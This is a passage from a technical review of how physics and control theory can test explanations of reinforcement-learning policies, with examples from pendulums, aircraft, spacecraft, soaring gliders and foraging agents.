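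The agents are less suitable than the setup. Greco used a single random seed and evaluated each pair of dogfighting agents in only ten episodes. In a simpler task, flying to a random point, the best agents succeeded in 44% of 100 runs. After the longest training with full information, one dogfighting agent landed an average of 15 shots per episode and its opponent 1.7. Wasting energy may seldom have hurt the stronger agent against such a weak opponent, so it may have had little reason to learn to manage energy. A fair test would need several independently trained agents and opponents good enough to exploit a loss of energy.

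## Which checks can physics and control theory supply?

Nobody can calculate the best way to fly a dogfight, so energy-maneuverability theory can test only parts of an explanation. Physics and control theory offer other checks, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: dimensional analysis, symmetry, energy balance, limiting cases, the known form of an optimal control, and an exact solution. The weaker checks can rule out an explanation even when nobody knows the best policy, while the stronger ones predict particular actions, but only for a policy close to optimal.

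### Units and symmetry

Physical quantities can be added or compared only if they have the same units. Suppose someone explains that a lander fires its engine "when its speed exceeds a fifth of its height". Speed is in metres per second and height is in metres, so the "fifth" must be 0.2 per second, which means the lander fires when it is less than five seconds from impact at its current speed. A network can learn such a constant, so the explanation may still be right, but checking the units shows that it depends on a time constant it doesn't state.

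Physics also suggests a test of whether the lander compares its height $h$ with its stopping distance. If it does, only the unitless ratio $v^2/(ah)$ should matter, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its net deceleration at full thrust. Changing the speed distinguishes this rule from one that fires when the lander is five seconds from the ground at its current speed. With $a$ at 2 m/s², both rules fire at 100 m when the speed is 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s the five-second rule fires at 50 m and the stopping-distance rule at 25 m.

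The same reasoning works where the physics is too complicated to solve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026) describes an agent that damps the vibrations of two cylinders, one behind the other, in a flow. A defining feature of its strategy is an unusually high operating frequency. If the policy is responding to the flow, this frequency should scale roughly with the flow speed divided by the cylinder's diameter. Doubling the speed should then roughly double the frequency, whereas a memorised frequency would stay the same.

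Symmetry checks need even less theory. For a cart on a level track, reversing the signs of its position and velocity should reverse its thrust. If it doesn't, "it pushes towards the centre in proportion to its distance" cannot fully explain the policy. Such a check exposed the imbalance in the air-combat agent that Saldiran and colleagues trained. But a symmetric task guarantees only that the mirror image of an optimal policy is also optimal. A pendulum hanging at rest can start by swinging left or right, so always starting to the left is not a mistake.

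### Energy balance: the pendulum

A common exercise in control is to swing a pendulum up to its balance point with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Let $\theta$ be the angle from upright, $\omega$ the rate at which it changes, $m$ the mass at the end of a light rod of length $l$, and $u$ the motor's torque. If we set the energy to zero for a pendulum at rest upright, then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}ml^2\omega^2 + mgl(\cos\theta - 1)$$

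Without friction, the pendulum obeys $ml^2\dot\omega = mgl\sin\theta + u$, where the dot means rate of change. Differentiating $E$ and substituting this equation cancels the gravity terms:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \omega(ml^2\dot\omega - mgl\sin\theta) = u\omega$$

The motor adds energy when it pushes in the direction of motion and removes energy when it pushes against the motion. A successful policy could be explained as pumping energy until $E$ reaches zero, or as pushing towards upright. These two explanations agree on the direction of the push about half the time.

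| Energy | Pendulum is moving | "It pumps energy" | "It pushes towards upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | towards upright | pushes towards upright | pushes towards upright |
| Too low | away from upright | pushes away from upright | pushes towards upright |
| Too high | towards upright | pushes away from upright | pushes towards upright |
| Too high | away from upright | pushes towards upright | pushes towards upright |

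Every policy obeys this equation, as with the aircraft's energy, so the evidence comes from which way the policy pushes in the two middle rows.

If the motor is weak enough, the energy balance can refute the second explanation without a record of the torque. For example, suppose a 1 kg pendulum, 1 m long, has a motor limited to 2 N·m and starts from rest at the bottom. If the motor always pushes towards upright, it adds energy on the way up and removes the same amount on the way down, so the pendulum never swings more than about 24° from the bottom. If the motor pushes with the motion, successive swings reach about 24°, 49° and 78°. A policy that gets this pendulum upright must therefore sometimes push away from upright.

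*Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent whose torque flips sharply between its positive and negative maximum, and interprets this as a "bang-bang" strategy for pumping energy. Either explanation in the table could produce sharp flips, but they predict flips at different points in the swing. While energy is low, a pumping policy should flip when the pendulum reverses direction. A policy that pushes towards upright should flip when the pendulum passes its lowest point.

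### Limiting cases

Setting one quantity to an extreme value can make the right behaviour obvious. A constant torque above about 7.1 N·m can lift the same pendulum upright without swinging it back and forth first. If a policy pumps because its motor is weak, an agent retrained with a 10 N·m motor should have little need to pump. If it still does, the weak motor is not the whole reason, and a penalty for using torque would be worth investigating as another cause.

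One can also use limits to check the curve an attribution produces. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) plots Shapley values against the inputs of a controller for industrial compressed air, to help judge whether the agent has learned "physically plausible mappings". One would expect such a controller to supply less air as the pressure nears its upper limit. If the curve shows otherwise, the explanation may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a bad controller. To find out which, one can raise the pressure reading and see how the controller responds.

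### The form of an optimal control

Control theory can often determine the general shape of the best strategy even when nobody has calculated it. The main tool is Pontryagin's principle, which Lev Pontryagin and colleagues set out in a 1962 book. The principle gives each state variable a *co-state* $\lambda$, which is the rate at which the best achievable future cost changes as that variable changes. At every moment, the optimal action minimises the *Hamiltonian*, which is the current cost plus the sum of each co-state times its variable's rate of change.

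Consider a frictionless cart with position $x$, velocity $v$ and thrust $u$ between −1 and 1, which must stop at the centre as quickly as possible. Each second costs 1, so

$$H = 1 + \lambda_x v + \lambda_v u$$

The thrust appears only in the last term, so the best choice is always full thrust in whichever direction makes that term negative. Here $\lambda_v$ changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once. The optimal cart therefore uses full thrust one way and then the other, switching when the remaining distance equals its stopping distance. If the cost includes $u^2$, the best thrust varies smoothly instead. The form of the thrust can therefore refute a claim about what an optimal policy is optimising.

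The form is an unreliable guide for a learned policy, which is never exactly optimal. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained agents on this cart and scored them by the number of steps they took. Agents trained with a standard algorithm averaged 31.6 steps, close to the 30.3 of a hand-built optimal controller, but used at least 90% of full thrust in only 32% of steps. Agents trained with an algorithm modified to make extreme actions easier to learn were near full thrust in 99% of steps but reached the goal only 2% of the time, because they did not switch direction properly.

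A check for full thrust alone would have rejected the good policy and accepted the bad one. Some of the gentler thrust may not have hurt the score, since the score counts whole steps and a slightly weaker push can take the same number of steps. Checking when the policy switches would be more informative. Even a perfect match in form would not prove that a policy is optimal, because Pontryagin's principle is only a necessary condition, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, and some controls that are not optimal also satisfy it.

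### An exact solution: the cart again

The strongest check comes from a task that someone has solved completely. Keep the cart, remove the limit on thrust, and let the cost be the total of $x^2 + u^2$ over time. The best achievable future cost has the form $V = ax^2 + 2bxv + cv^2$. Along the best path, $V$ must fall exactly as fast as the cost builds up:

$$\min_u\left[x^2 + u^2 + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}v + \frac{\partial V}{\partial v}u\right] = 0$$

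The minimum is at $u = -(bx + cv)$. Substituting this and collecting the terms in $x^2$, $xv$ and $v^2$ gives $b^2 = 1$, $a = bc$ and $c^2 = 2b$. The solution that keeps the cart stable is $b = 1$ and $a = c = \sqrt{2}$, so the optimal control is

$$u = -x - \sqrt{2}\,v$$

An attribution for an optimal policy must therefore recover slopes of −1 for position and about −1.41 for velocity. Shapley values recover these slopes if the calculation treats the two inputs as independent, since the credit for position is then $-(x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average position. If the calculation accounts for correlations between the inputs, as the method of Beechey and colleagues does, the slopes can change even though the policy is the same. For example, if the velocity averages $-0.5x$ in the recorded states, the slope for position shrinks from −1 to about −0.65.

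If an attribution gives a velocity slope of −0.9, either the attribution is wrong or the policy is not optimal, and running the policy can show which. An optimal cart released from rest overshoots the centre by about 4% of its starting distance, while a cart whose policy has a slope of −0.9 overshoots by about 20%. One can also change the velocity input slightly and measure the change in thrust.

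Units give a further prediction. The cost $x^2 + u^2$ adds a squared distance to a squared acceleration, so there must be a hidden factor $r$, equal to 1 s⁴, in front of $u^2$. With the factor included,

$$u = -\frac{x}{\sqrt{r}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,v}{r^{1/4}}$$

If someone makes thrust 16 times as costly and retrains the agent, the slopes should shrink to −0.25 and about −0.71.

These comparisons need a tolerance because the slopes an agent learns for steering a slow vehicle can vary slightly between training runs, as *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) notes. Engineers solve larger problems of this kind with the Riccati equation. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a solution to measure how far its agents' performance falls short of the best possible. Researchers could also use that solution to grade the agents' attributions.

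### Linear laws from a flight controller

Van Zijl obtained slopes of this kind for a much more complicated machine, a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. Conventional controllers set the target pitch and roll rates, and the agent moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder to achieve them. The agent kept learning during the flight, which changed its network's weights. Shapley calculations need a fixed network, so van Zijl wrote an algorithm to find stretches of flight in which the weights hardly changed. These covered 77% of the flight for the elevator and 68% for the ailerons and rudder.

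Within each stretch, the Shapley value of every input followed a straight line. Averaging the slopes gave a simple law for the elevator:

$$\delta_e = -0.408\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta + 0.746\,(q - q_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $q$ is the pitch rate, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the desired pitch rate, $\alpha$ is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and $\theta$ is now the aircraft's pitch angle. A positive $\delta_e$ pushes the nose down.

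The pitch rate $q$ appears in the law both directly and through the error. Collecting the terms gives $0.338q - 0.746q_{\text{ref}}$, so the overall response to a faster pitch is stabilising, as van Zijl notes. The negative slope for $q$ alone looks dangerous because it means that the elevator pushes the nose up further when it is already rising. Van Zijl explains that the air resists pitching and the elevator has to overcome this resistance. How much of the elevator command is attributed to $q$ depends partly on the designers' choice to supply the error as a separate input.

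The explanation can be made quantitative. Let $M_q$ be the pitching moment that the air produces per unit of pitch rate, and $M_\delta$ the moment per unit of elevator deflection. To hold a steady pitch rate with no error and the other inputs unchanged, the elevator must satisfy $M_q q + M_\delta\delta_e = 0$, so the slope of elevator deflection against pitch rate is $-M_q/M_\delta$. Both moments are negative, so the sign matches. A stricter test would be to compare the size of the slope with the simulator's aerodynamic data, or to double $M_q$ and let the agent adapt.

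Van Zijl then replaced the agent with fixed linear laws and flew the same route. The aircraft remained stable and the ailerons moved almost as before, but the pitch rate was consistently off target. Van Zijl suggested that the agent had been adapting to changes in airspeed, but the airspeed seemed to change after the slopes did, which counts against that explanation. The flight shows that a linear law reproduces most of what the controller does. Van Zijl acknowledges that the method explains "what" the agent learned and not "why".

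In another flight, van Zijl weakened the ailerons after 67 seconds. The captions describe a 25% loss of effectiveness, but according to the text, the simulator multiplied the aileron commands by 0.25, which is a 75% loss. To produce the same roll from the same inputs, the agent would have to make its aileron slopes a third steeper after a 25% loss and four times as steep after a 75% loss. Van Zijl reports that the slopes for roll rate, roll angle and roll-rate error became steeper, and that the agent was following its roll commands closely again after about 50 seconds.

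The rudder slopes also became steeper, although the rudder was working normally and could in theory have kept its old control law. The aircraft's sideways slip then peaked at about 0.5°, compared with 0.1° in the flight without a failure. Van Zijl thinks this happened because one network controls both the ailerons and the rudder, so learning about one disturbs the other. The attribution was useful here because it did not match the theory. Giving the rudder its own network and repeating the failure would test van Zijl's explanation.

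### Spacecraft and flows

Spacecraft are good test cases because engineers know the equations of motion accurately and can compute reference trajectories from Pontryagin's principle. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) trained small networks for four simulated missions. Their results show how a reference solution could mislead someone judging an explanation, although they compared only behaviour, not explanations.

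| Mission and goal | Reference solution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a circular orbit around the Sun in the least time | 4.481 years | 4.522 years (0.91% longer) |
| Reach Mars on the least fuel | 634.3 kg left | 611.0 kg left (3.66% less) |
| Land on comet 67P on the least fuel | 99.785 kg left | 99.820 kg left (0.035% more) |

The agent used extra fuel on the Mars mission, but its reward included the fuel still needed to match Mars's motion. It arrived at 380 m/s relative to the planet, compared with 962 m/s for the reference at the same boundary. The agent had also trained from varied starting points. When Holt and colleagues added errors to the starting position and velocity, it reached its target in every test, while a network trained to imitate optimal trajectories did so in 4%. An explanation that the agent "burns too much fuel" would overlook both the different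 objective and the safety margin.

On the comet mission, the agent used about a sixth less fuel than the supposedly optimal reference solution, though the saving was tiny compared with the craft's mass. In a frame rotating with the comet, the agent made half a turn around it, while the reference made one and a half. Holt and colleagues confirmed that their reference was only a local optimum, meaning that small changes could not improve it but a quite different route could.

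Conventional methods usually solve for one trajectory from one starting point, while a policy chooses an action in every state (*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, 2026). Agreement along one trajectory therefore leaves the policy untested in most states.

Researchers can measure how a small action would change the outcome even in flows that nobody can solve exactly. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) does this for a controller that uses rotation to influence a wake with a regular cycle of vortex shedding. According to a detailed simulation, the strongest rotation should come between 124° and 163° of the cycle. Policies trained through a faster, learned model of the flow rotated most strongly between 77° and 122°, and at the end of training they did slightly worse than no control. The learned model's predictions of an action's effect had a correlation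 of 0.996 with the detailed simulation where the researchers compared them, but training had taken the policies outside that region.

The researchers started a policy from a simple law extracted from their measurements and kept it near that law. This policy improved the objective by 3.33%, less than the 3.83% achieved by the law alone. The timing check could refute a claim that the first policies "act when rotation helps most", even though the best possible controller is unknown.

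Explanations of flow control can also be too broad. In *Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026), agents improved the flow at one sensor, and the paper calls the result a local strategy. The reward and the measurements don't support the broader explanation that the strategy keeps the flow attached to the wall.

### Physics used in training

These checks, like those from any domain theory, are weaker evidence if the same physics was used to train the policy. The imitation network on the circular-orbit mission came within 0.30% of the reference time, closer than the reinforcement-learning agent. But Holt and colleagues had trained it on 400,000 trajectories that satisfy Pontryagin's principle, so the match mainly shows that the network imitated its training data well. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical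 Control* (2026) builds its training targets from the all-or-nothing form of optimal control, so finding that form in the trained policy would provide little independent confirmation.

The network's design can have the same effect. Van Zijl's network has no constant terms and uses an activation function that is symmetric about zero. Reversing every input therefore reverses the aileron and rudder commands, whatever the agent has learned, so a left-right symmetry check would pass even before training. The network is also almost linear when its inputs are small, which may partly explain the straight lines.

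Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, used the same theory as both a check and a training aid, and reported the results separately. Their agents had to bring a simplified model of a nerve cell to rest while observing only its voltage. The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories and tested whether a linear probe could read the optimal co-state from each network's memory. Because the co-state depends on the state, a probe given the true state already scored 0.870 out of 1. Of six network types trained on reward alone, only one clearly beat the baseline for the states it visited.

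Leeftink and colleagues then added a training term that pushed the memory towards an estimate of the co-state. With this term, five of the six network types beat the baseline, and the score of one common type, the GRU, rose from 0.870 to 0.950. The higher score shows that the term worked, but only the networks trained on reward alone can show whether agents learn to represent the co-state without being taught to.

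## Do learned soaring strategies agree with the theory of soaring flight?

Learned soaring strategies mostly match the theory, which glider pilots and physicists worked out long before anyone trained an agent to soar. One learned policy has flown outdoors as well as in simulation. However, some of the agreement with theory comes from how researchers set up the training, and one published explanation conflicts with basic physics.

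### What the theory prescribes

A glider has no engine, so it is always sinking through the air. It climbs only if the air rises faster than the glider sinks. Mohamed, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting*, set out every way a bird or aircraft can take energy from the air. The air must either rise or vary in velocity from place to place or from moment to moment, so a steady, uniform horizontal wind supplies no energy.

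*Thermals* are columns or bubbles of warm, rising air. A glider can't hover in one, so it circles near the core, where the air usually rises fastest. Banking more steeply tightens the circle but also makes the glider sink faster. The table shows this trade-off in a wide and a narrow thermal, for a small glider that flies at 8 m/s and sinks at 0.9 m/s with its wings level. In both thermals, the air rises at 2 m/s in the centre and more slowly further out, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 m (wide) or 20 m (narrow).

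| Bank angle | Radius of circle | Sink rate | Climb in wide thermal | Climb in narrow thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 25 m | 0.95 m/s | 0.81 m/s | −0.04 m/s |
| 30° | 13 m | 1.12 m/s | 0.82 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

The two bank angles do almost equally well in the wide thermal, so theory gives no reason to expect one over the other. In the narrow thermal, only the steeper turn works.

Between thermals, the pilot has to choose a speed. Flying faster brings the next thermal closer but uses up more height on the way. Paul MacCready, who *Thermal soaring flight of birds and unmanned aerial vehicles* (2010) notes was also the 1956 gliding world champion, published the standard rule. Suppose the glider flies at speed $v$, sinks at a rate $s(v)$, and will climb at a rate $c$ in the next thermal. The time to cover a distance $L$ and regain the lost height is

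$$T = \frac{L}{v} + \frac{L\,s(v)}{v\,c}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best speed:

$$v\,s'(v) = s(v) + c$$

*Comparing bird and human soaring strategies* (2009) presents the same condition graphically, as a tangent drawn from the point $c$ on the vertical axis to the curve of vertical speed against horizontal speed.

An invented sailplane that sinks at $s(v) = 0.0000224\,v^3 + 8.75/v$ m/s when flying at $v$ m/s glides furthest at 25 m/s. Under the rule, it should fly at 32.5 m/s towards a thermal that will lift it at 1 m/s, and at 42.4 m/s towards one that will lift it at 3 m/s. For the stronger thermal, following the rule instead of gliding at 25 m/s raises the average speed from 20.3 m/s to 25.9 m/s. But small errors make little difference. Flying 2 m/s too slowly towards the weaker thermal reduces the average speed by only 0.5%, so training would put little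 pressure on an agent to follow the rule exactly.

### Which cues does a glider need?

The theory does not specify what a glider should sense in order to find the core, and simple centring rules fail when the air is even modestly turbulent. Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, trained gliders in a simulated box of air, 1 km on each side and heated from below. They considered four cues:

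- the vertical speed of the wind
- its vertical acceleration, meaning how quickly that speed changes along the glider's path
- the difference in vertical wind between the two wingtips, which rolls the glider and which they call torque
- temperature

They tested 16 combinations of these cues and compared them by the average height gained in trials lasting two and a half minutes. Acceleration and torque worked best as a pair, while vertical speed and temperature contributed little. The researchers' explanation is that acceleration shows whether lift is increasing ahead and torque shows whether it is stronger to the left or right, but vertical speed alone does not show where the core is. This makes geometrical sense, but they offered it after seeing the results.

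The researchers trained a new agent for each combination of cues, and retraining mainly shows which cues are useful for the task. Here it also limits which cues each policy can be using, because each policy is a lookup table and can't respond to temperature if the table has no temperature column. The reward combined vertical wind speed with vertical acceleration, which favoured one of the winning cues and could have biased the comparison. But the researchers ranked the cues by height gained, and performance changed little when they varied the weight on acceleration.

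Turbulence also changed the policy. When both cues were weak, a glider trained in gentle turbulence turned as tightly as it could, while one trained in strong turbulence flew straight. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as filtering out brief eddies and reacting only to changes large enough to signal a real downdraft. They also call the policy risk-averse, which is a different explanation. Retraining without the large penalty for hitting the ground would help to separate the two, because a glider that was avoiding a crash should then take more risks, while one that turns less only to filter out noise should behave much as before.

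The researchers did predict one result. Controlling the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and therefore the speed, made little difference inside a thermal, but they expected it to matter between thermals. They tested this on a simple track of rising and sinking columns of air. The glider learned to speed up in sinking air and slow down in rising air, as the theory prescribes. Comparing its speeds with those given by MacCready's formula would be a stricter test.

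### A learned policy in real thermals

In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues (2018) then trained a real glider with a two-metre wingspan. It collected experience over 15 days, choosing its actions at random on 12 of them. The policy used acceleration, torque and the current bank angle, giving 45 possible states. In each state, the glider could increase, decrease or keep its bank angle.

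Measuring the wind was difficult because the glider's own movements can look like gusts. When it rolls into a turn, for example, its vertical speed changes even in still air. The researchers modelled these effects and subtracted them. Without this correction, the claim that the policy responds to the wind would have been partly false, because the policy would also have been responding to the glider's manoeuvres.

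When torque is neutral, the learned table resembles rules that the glider pilot Helmut Reichmann published decades earlier: bank less when the climb improves and more when it worsens. Nobody had given the agent these rules, so the resemblance is good evidence that they suit real thermals. The policy also turns the glider towards the wing with more lift. The researchers averaged the data with its mirror image before computing the policy, so its left-right symmetry is not evidence of anything. But the averaging could not have determined whether the glider turns towards or away from the lift, so turning towards it is a real result.

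The researchers compared 49 three-minute flights using the policy with 37 using random actions. The policy's median climb rate was 0.35 m/s higher. This shows that the policy works outdoors, but not that it outperforms Reichmann's rules or that torque contributes to its success. Their comparison with an acceleration-only policy was limited to simulation. To test torque's contribution outdoors, one could replace the live torque reading with a recording from another flight and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

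The same study predicted that doubling a glider's wingspan would make its torque measurements only 12% more reliable. The difference in lift between the wingtips due to the thermal grows in proportion to the wingspan $l$, but a wider glider also picks up larger and stronger eddies, and the noise from these grows as $l^{5/6}$. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows only as $l^{1/6}$. Simulations matched this prediction, but their turbulence follows the same scaling laws as the derivation, so a proper test would need real gliders of different sizes.

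### Soaring in a wind

Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, trained a neural network to fly a glider in a simulated thermal that drifts with a wind of up to 6 m/s. The network received the wind speed and the glider's ground speed, climb rate, bank angle, angle of attack and direction relative to the wind, with a memory of the previous eight seconds.

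According to the equations of motion, the best possible climb rate in a steady circle was 0.72 m/s. Without a thermal, a glider would sink at 0.75 m/s at best. In a 3 m/s wind, the agent came close to the theoretical limit, climbing at an average of 0.54 m/s after the first 20 seconds, which is 88% of the way from that sink rate to the best possible climb rate. The agent also circled near the thermal's core, but this is weaker evidence of agreement with the theory, because its training penalised distance from the centre. Agents trained without that penalty flew stably but spent little time near the thermal.

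Flato and colleagues write that the agent learned to convert horizontal wind into vertical speed when flying against it. But this wind is uniform and the thermal drifts with it, so someone drifting in a balloon would see the glider circling a stationary thermal in still air. The wind therefore can't add energy. The 0.72 m/s limit relies on the same change of viewpoint and does not depend on the wind speed.

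The agent's climb rate did vary around the circle, which still needs an explanation. Its circles were off-centre in stronger winds, so it may have passed closer to the core on one side. It may also have been exchanging airspeed for height. Calculating its energy height from airspeed would help distinguish these possibilities, but using ground speed would be misleading. At an airspeed of 15 m/s in a 5 m/s wind, a glider moves over the ground at 20 m/s downwind and 10 m/s upwind. Energy height calculated from ground speed would appear to change by about 15 m between the two directions, even if the glider gained no energy from the air.

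Retraining the agent without wind speed as an input made it much less efficient across the range of winds. That seems odd if the wind is irrelevant to the physics. It is probably because the agent receives its speed over the ground and needs the wind speed to work out how it is moving through the air. If so, an agent given its airspeed and its heading relative to the air should perform almost as well without the wind speed.

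To find out which inputs the trained network used, the researchers added noise to one input at a time. Performance was most sensitive to noise in the direction relative to the wind and least sensitive to noise in ground speed. This is more direct evidence about the policy than retraining, although the network can partly average out random noise over its memory. A constant error, such as reporting a 3 m/s wind as 5 m/s, would not average out.

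They also sorted the network's patterns of activity into four clusters. In the fully trained agent, three matched different parts of the circle and the fourth matched the initial search for the thermal. Similar clusters appeared in an agent that did not receive its direction relative to the wind, so that input alone does not explain them. But other inputs, such as ground speed, also rise and fall around the circle. The clusters show that the activity varies with the stage of the turn, but without intervening on them we can't tell whether they have separate functions.

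### Does the agent fly like a vulture?

Flato and colleagues compared their method with 243 recorded vulture flights, totalling 9.4 hours. The vultures and a vulture-sized agent had similar average climb rates and circling radii, but the researchers had chosen the simulated thermal to produce this match. They assumed that the vultures climbed as well as possible, then selected the thermal in which the best possible climb would have the vultures' average rate and radius. The match shows that the agent did well in that thermal, but it can't show that vultures fly optimally, because the researchers assumed this when choosing the thermal.

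Both the agent and the vultures flew downwind most often, although the researchers did not fit the direction of travel. Any bird that circles while drifting with the wind will do this, regardless of how it decides when to turn. At a steady airspeed of 15 m/s in a 5 m/s wind, it spends about 61% of its time moving downwind over the ground. A more useful comparison would subtract the wind first and look for differences that remain.

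### Removing inputs and rewards

Retraining without an input has a further weakness, which appears in a 2026 study of *dynamic soaring*. Albatrosses soar in this way, gaining energy by moving between layers of slower and faster wind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, trained simulated gliders to reach distant targets with different sets of inputs:

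| Inputs | Targets reached in tests |
|---|---|
| Full set | 97.3% |
| No information on how wind changes with height | 92.3% |
| Ground speed instead of airspeed | 97.9% |
| Wind given as a speed and an angle instead of two components | 62.4% |
| No wind information | 23.0% |

The researchers tested the last two types of agent on a narrower range of target directions because those agents had not learned the full range. Agents given a speed and an angle did much worse than agents given two velocity components, although both formats contain the same information. A fall in performance after retraining may therefore mean that the task became harder to learn, not that the agent lost information it needed. The ground-speed result also fits the explanation above for the wind-speed result, since an agent that knows the wind can convert ground speed into airspeed.

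The reward initially included a formula for energy gained from the wind. Chen and colleagues removed that term and retrained the agents, which still reached 94.5% of targets. These targets were too far to reach by gliding alone, so the agents must have learned to gather energy without a direct reward for it.

With the full reward, the agents turned upwind in the slow layer, climbed, turned downwind in the fast layer and descended, which is the established pattern for dynamic soaring. The researchers attributed the fall in performance when the wind varied over short distances to the glider's turning ability. From its mass and wing area, they estimated that it needs about 87 m to turn round, which is close to the scale of wind variation at which performance dropped. They proposed this explanation after seeing the drop, but the estimate could have failed to match it. Their simulator uses Euler's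 method, which let Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gain energy from nothing, so it would also be worth checking the energy balance. They limited the agent to about 17 decisions a second partly to prevent it from exploiting such errors.

### Hypotheses about birds

*Learning to soar using atmospheric thermals*, a thesis covering both of the Reddy studies, describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate hypotheses about how birds soar. One hypothesis is that birds sense vertical acceleration and the difference in lift between their wings. The field study showed that a glider can measure these cues and use them to climb, but birds might rely on something else, such as visual signs of a thermal. The researchers left this question for experiments on birds to answer, and as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have settled it.

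A second hypothesis is about why birds glide more slowly than MacCready's rule prescribes. Vansteelant (2017) reports that honey buzzards glided on average 2.05 m/s below the time-optimal speed, although they flew faster when their climb rates were higher, as the rule predicts. One existing explanation is that birds can't be sure where the next thermal is or how strong it will be. Reddy and colleagues suggested another explanation in their simulated study, which is turbulence between thermals. Their suggestion goes beyond their results, because the cautious behaviour they measured in their agents was inside thermals.

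Birds may also have a different objective. *Adaptive cross-country optimisation strategies in thermal soaring birds* (Keskin, Duriez and colleagues, 2024) considers strategies that maximise average speed, maximise the distance covered from a given height, or mix the two. A mixture could produce slow glides even in calm air. The turbulence hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that birds should slow down further on rougher days even when thermals are equally strong and equally far apart.

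Learned policies could also help test these explanations. The agent in *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has to reach as many waypoints as possible in a limited time, which is close to the objective behind MacCready's rule. The agent takes detours to avoid strongly sinking air. Researchers could strengthen the thermals and check whether the agent glides faster, then add turbulence between them and check whether it slows down.

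## Do agents that behave optimally also compute what the theory says?

Ecologists have an exact solution for when a bird should leave a bush whose berries are running out. Researchers can therefore ask whether a trained agent that leaves at the right time does so by making the comparison the theory describes. So far, agents in foraging tasks and simple games of chance have often behaved close to optimally, but their internal activity has matched the theory only in part.

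### The marginal value theorem

The solution is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Suppose that all patches of food are alike, that a patch yields $r(t)$ per step once the forager has been there for $t$ steps, and that reaching the next patch takes $T$ steps. A forager that stays for $t$ steps in every patch has an average yield of

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{t+T}\int_0^t r(u)\,du$$

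Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives the best leaving time $t^*$:

$$r(t^*) = R(t^*)$$

The forager should leave when the patch's current yield falls to the average yield across the environment, counting travel time, because staying longer would lower that average.

If the yield decays exponentially, so that $r(t) = r_0 e^{-\lambda t}$, the condition becomes

$$e^{\lambda t^*} - \lambda t^* - 1 = \lambda T$$

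With a decay rate of 0.01 per step, the forager should leave after about 86 steps when travel takes 50 steps, and after about 115 when travel takes 100. By then the yield has fallen to 42% and 32% of its starting value, respectively. The starting yield $r_0$ cancels out of the equation, so doubling the food in every patch should not change when the forager leaves. That would be easy to test in a trained agent, but neither of the foraging studies below varied the starting yield.

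Small errors reduce performance only slightly, as with a glider's speed between thermals. When travel takes 50 steps, staying for 102 steps instead of 86 lowers the average yield by 0.8%.

### What discounting does to the optimum

Charnov's forager maximises its average yield over the long run, whereas most reinforcement-learning agents maximise a discounted return. Let $V$ be the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Leaving now is worth $\gamma^T V$. Staying one more step earns $r(t)$ but delays everything after it by a step, so the agent should leave when

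$$r(t) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T V$$

The next patch is worth less because it lies in the future, and the best stay is therefore longer.

| Travel time | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.995$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 86 steps | 96 steps | 109 steps |
| 100 steps | 115 steps | 137 steps | 166 steps |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that leaves after 109 steps is behaving optimally for its discounted objective. Someone who compared it with the textbook theorem would wrongly conclude that it stays too long, and might try to explain this as, for example, a reluctance to travel.

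Wispinski and colleagues made both comparisons for their 12 foraging agents, three at each of four discount factors. The distance between the patches changed from one episode to the next. On average, the agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than Charnov's theorem prescribes. The researchers then calculated the discounted optimum by simulating the choice between staying and leaving and valuing each option over the next 5,000 steps. The agents stayed 0.9 steps longer than this optimum, which was not significantly different from zero.

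The 0.9 is an average over four distances. The agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres away and left too early when they were 12 metres away, so their errors partly cancelled. They stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre, which is less than the discounted theory requires. An agent that ignored distance and always left at the average of the best times would have had an average error of zero. The agents may have erred because they were unsure of the distance, which they had to learn by travelling. If so, their errors should shrink during an episode, since the distance stayed the same throughout.

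The standards also depend partly on the agents' own behaviour. The agents reportedly averaged 121.7 steps in a patch and 57.7 between patches. With that travel time, the equation above gives an optimum of about 91 steps, which would mean the agents overstayed by about 30. The published overstay is smaller, at least partly because the researchers estimated the environment's average yield from each agent's own episodes. An agent that wastes time lowers that average, which makes its optimal leaving time later. The discounted optimum also takes the agents' travel times as given, so comparing the agents with it tests when they left patches, not how directly they travelled between them.

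### Does the agent accumulate evidence?

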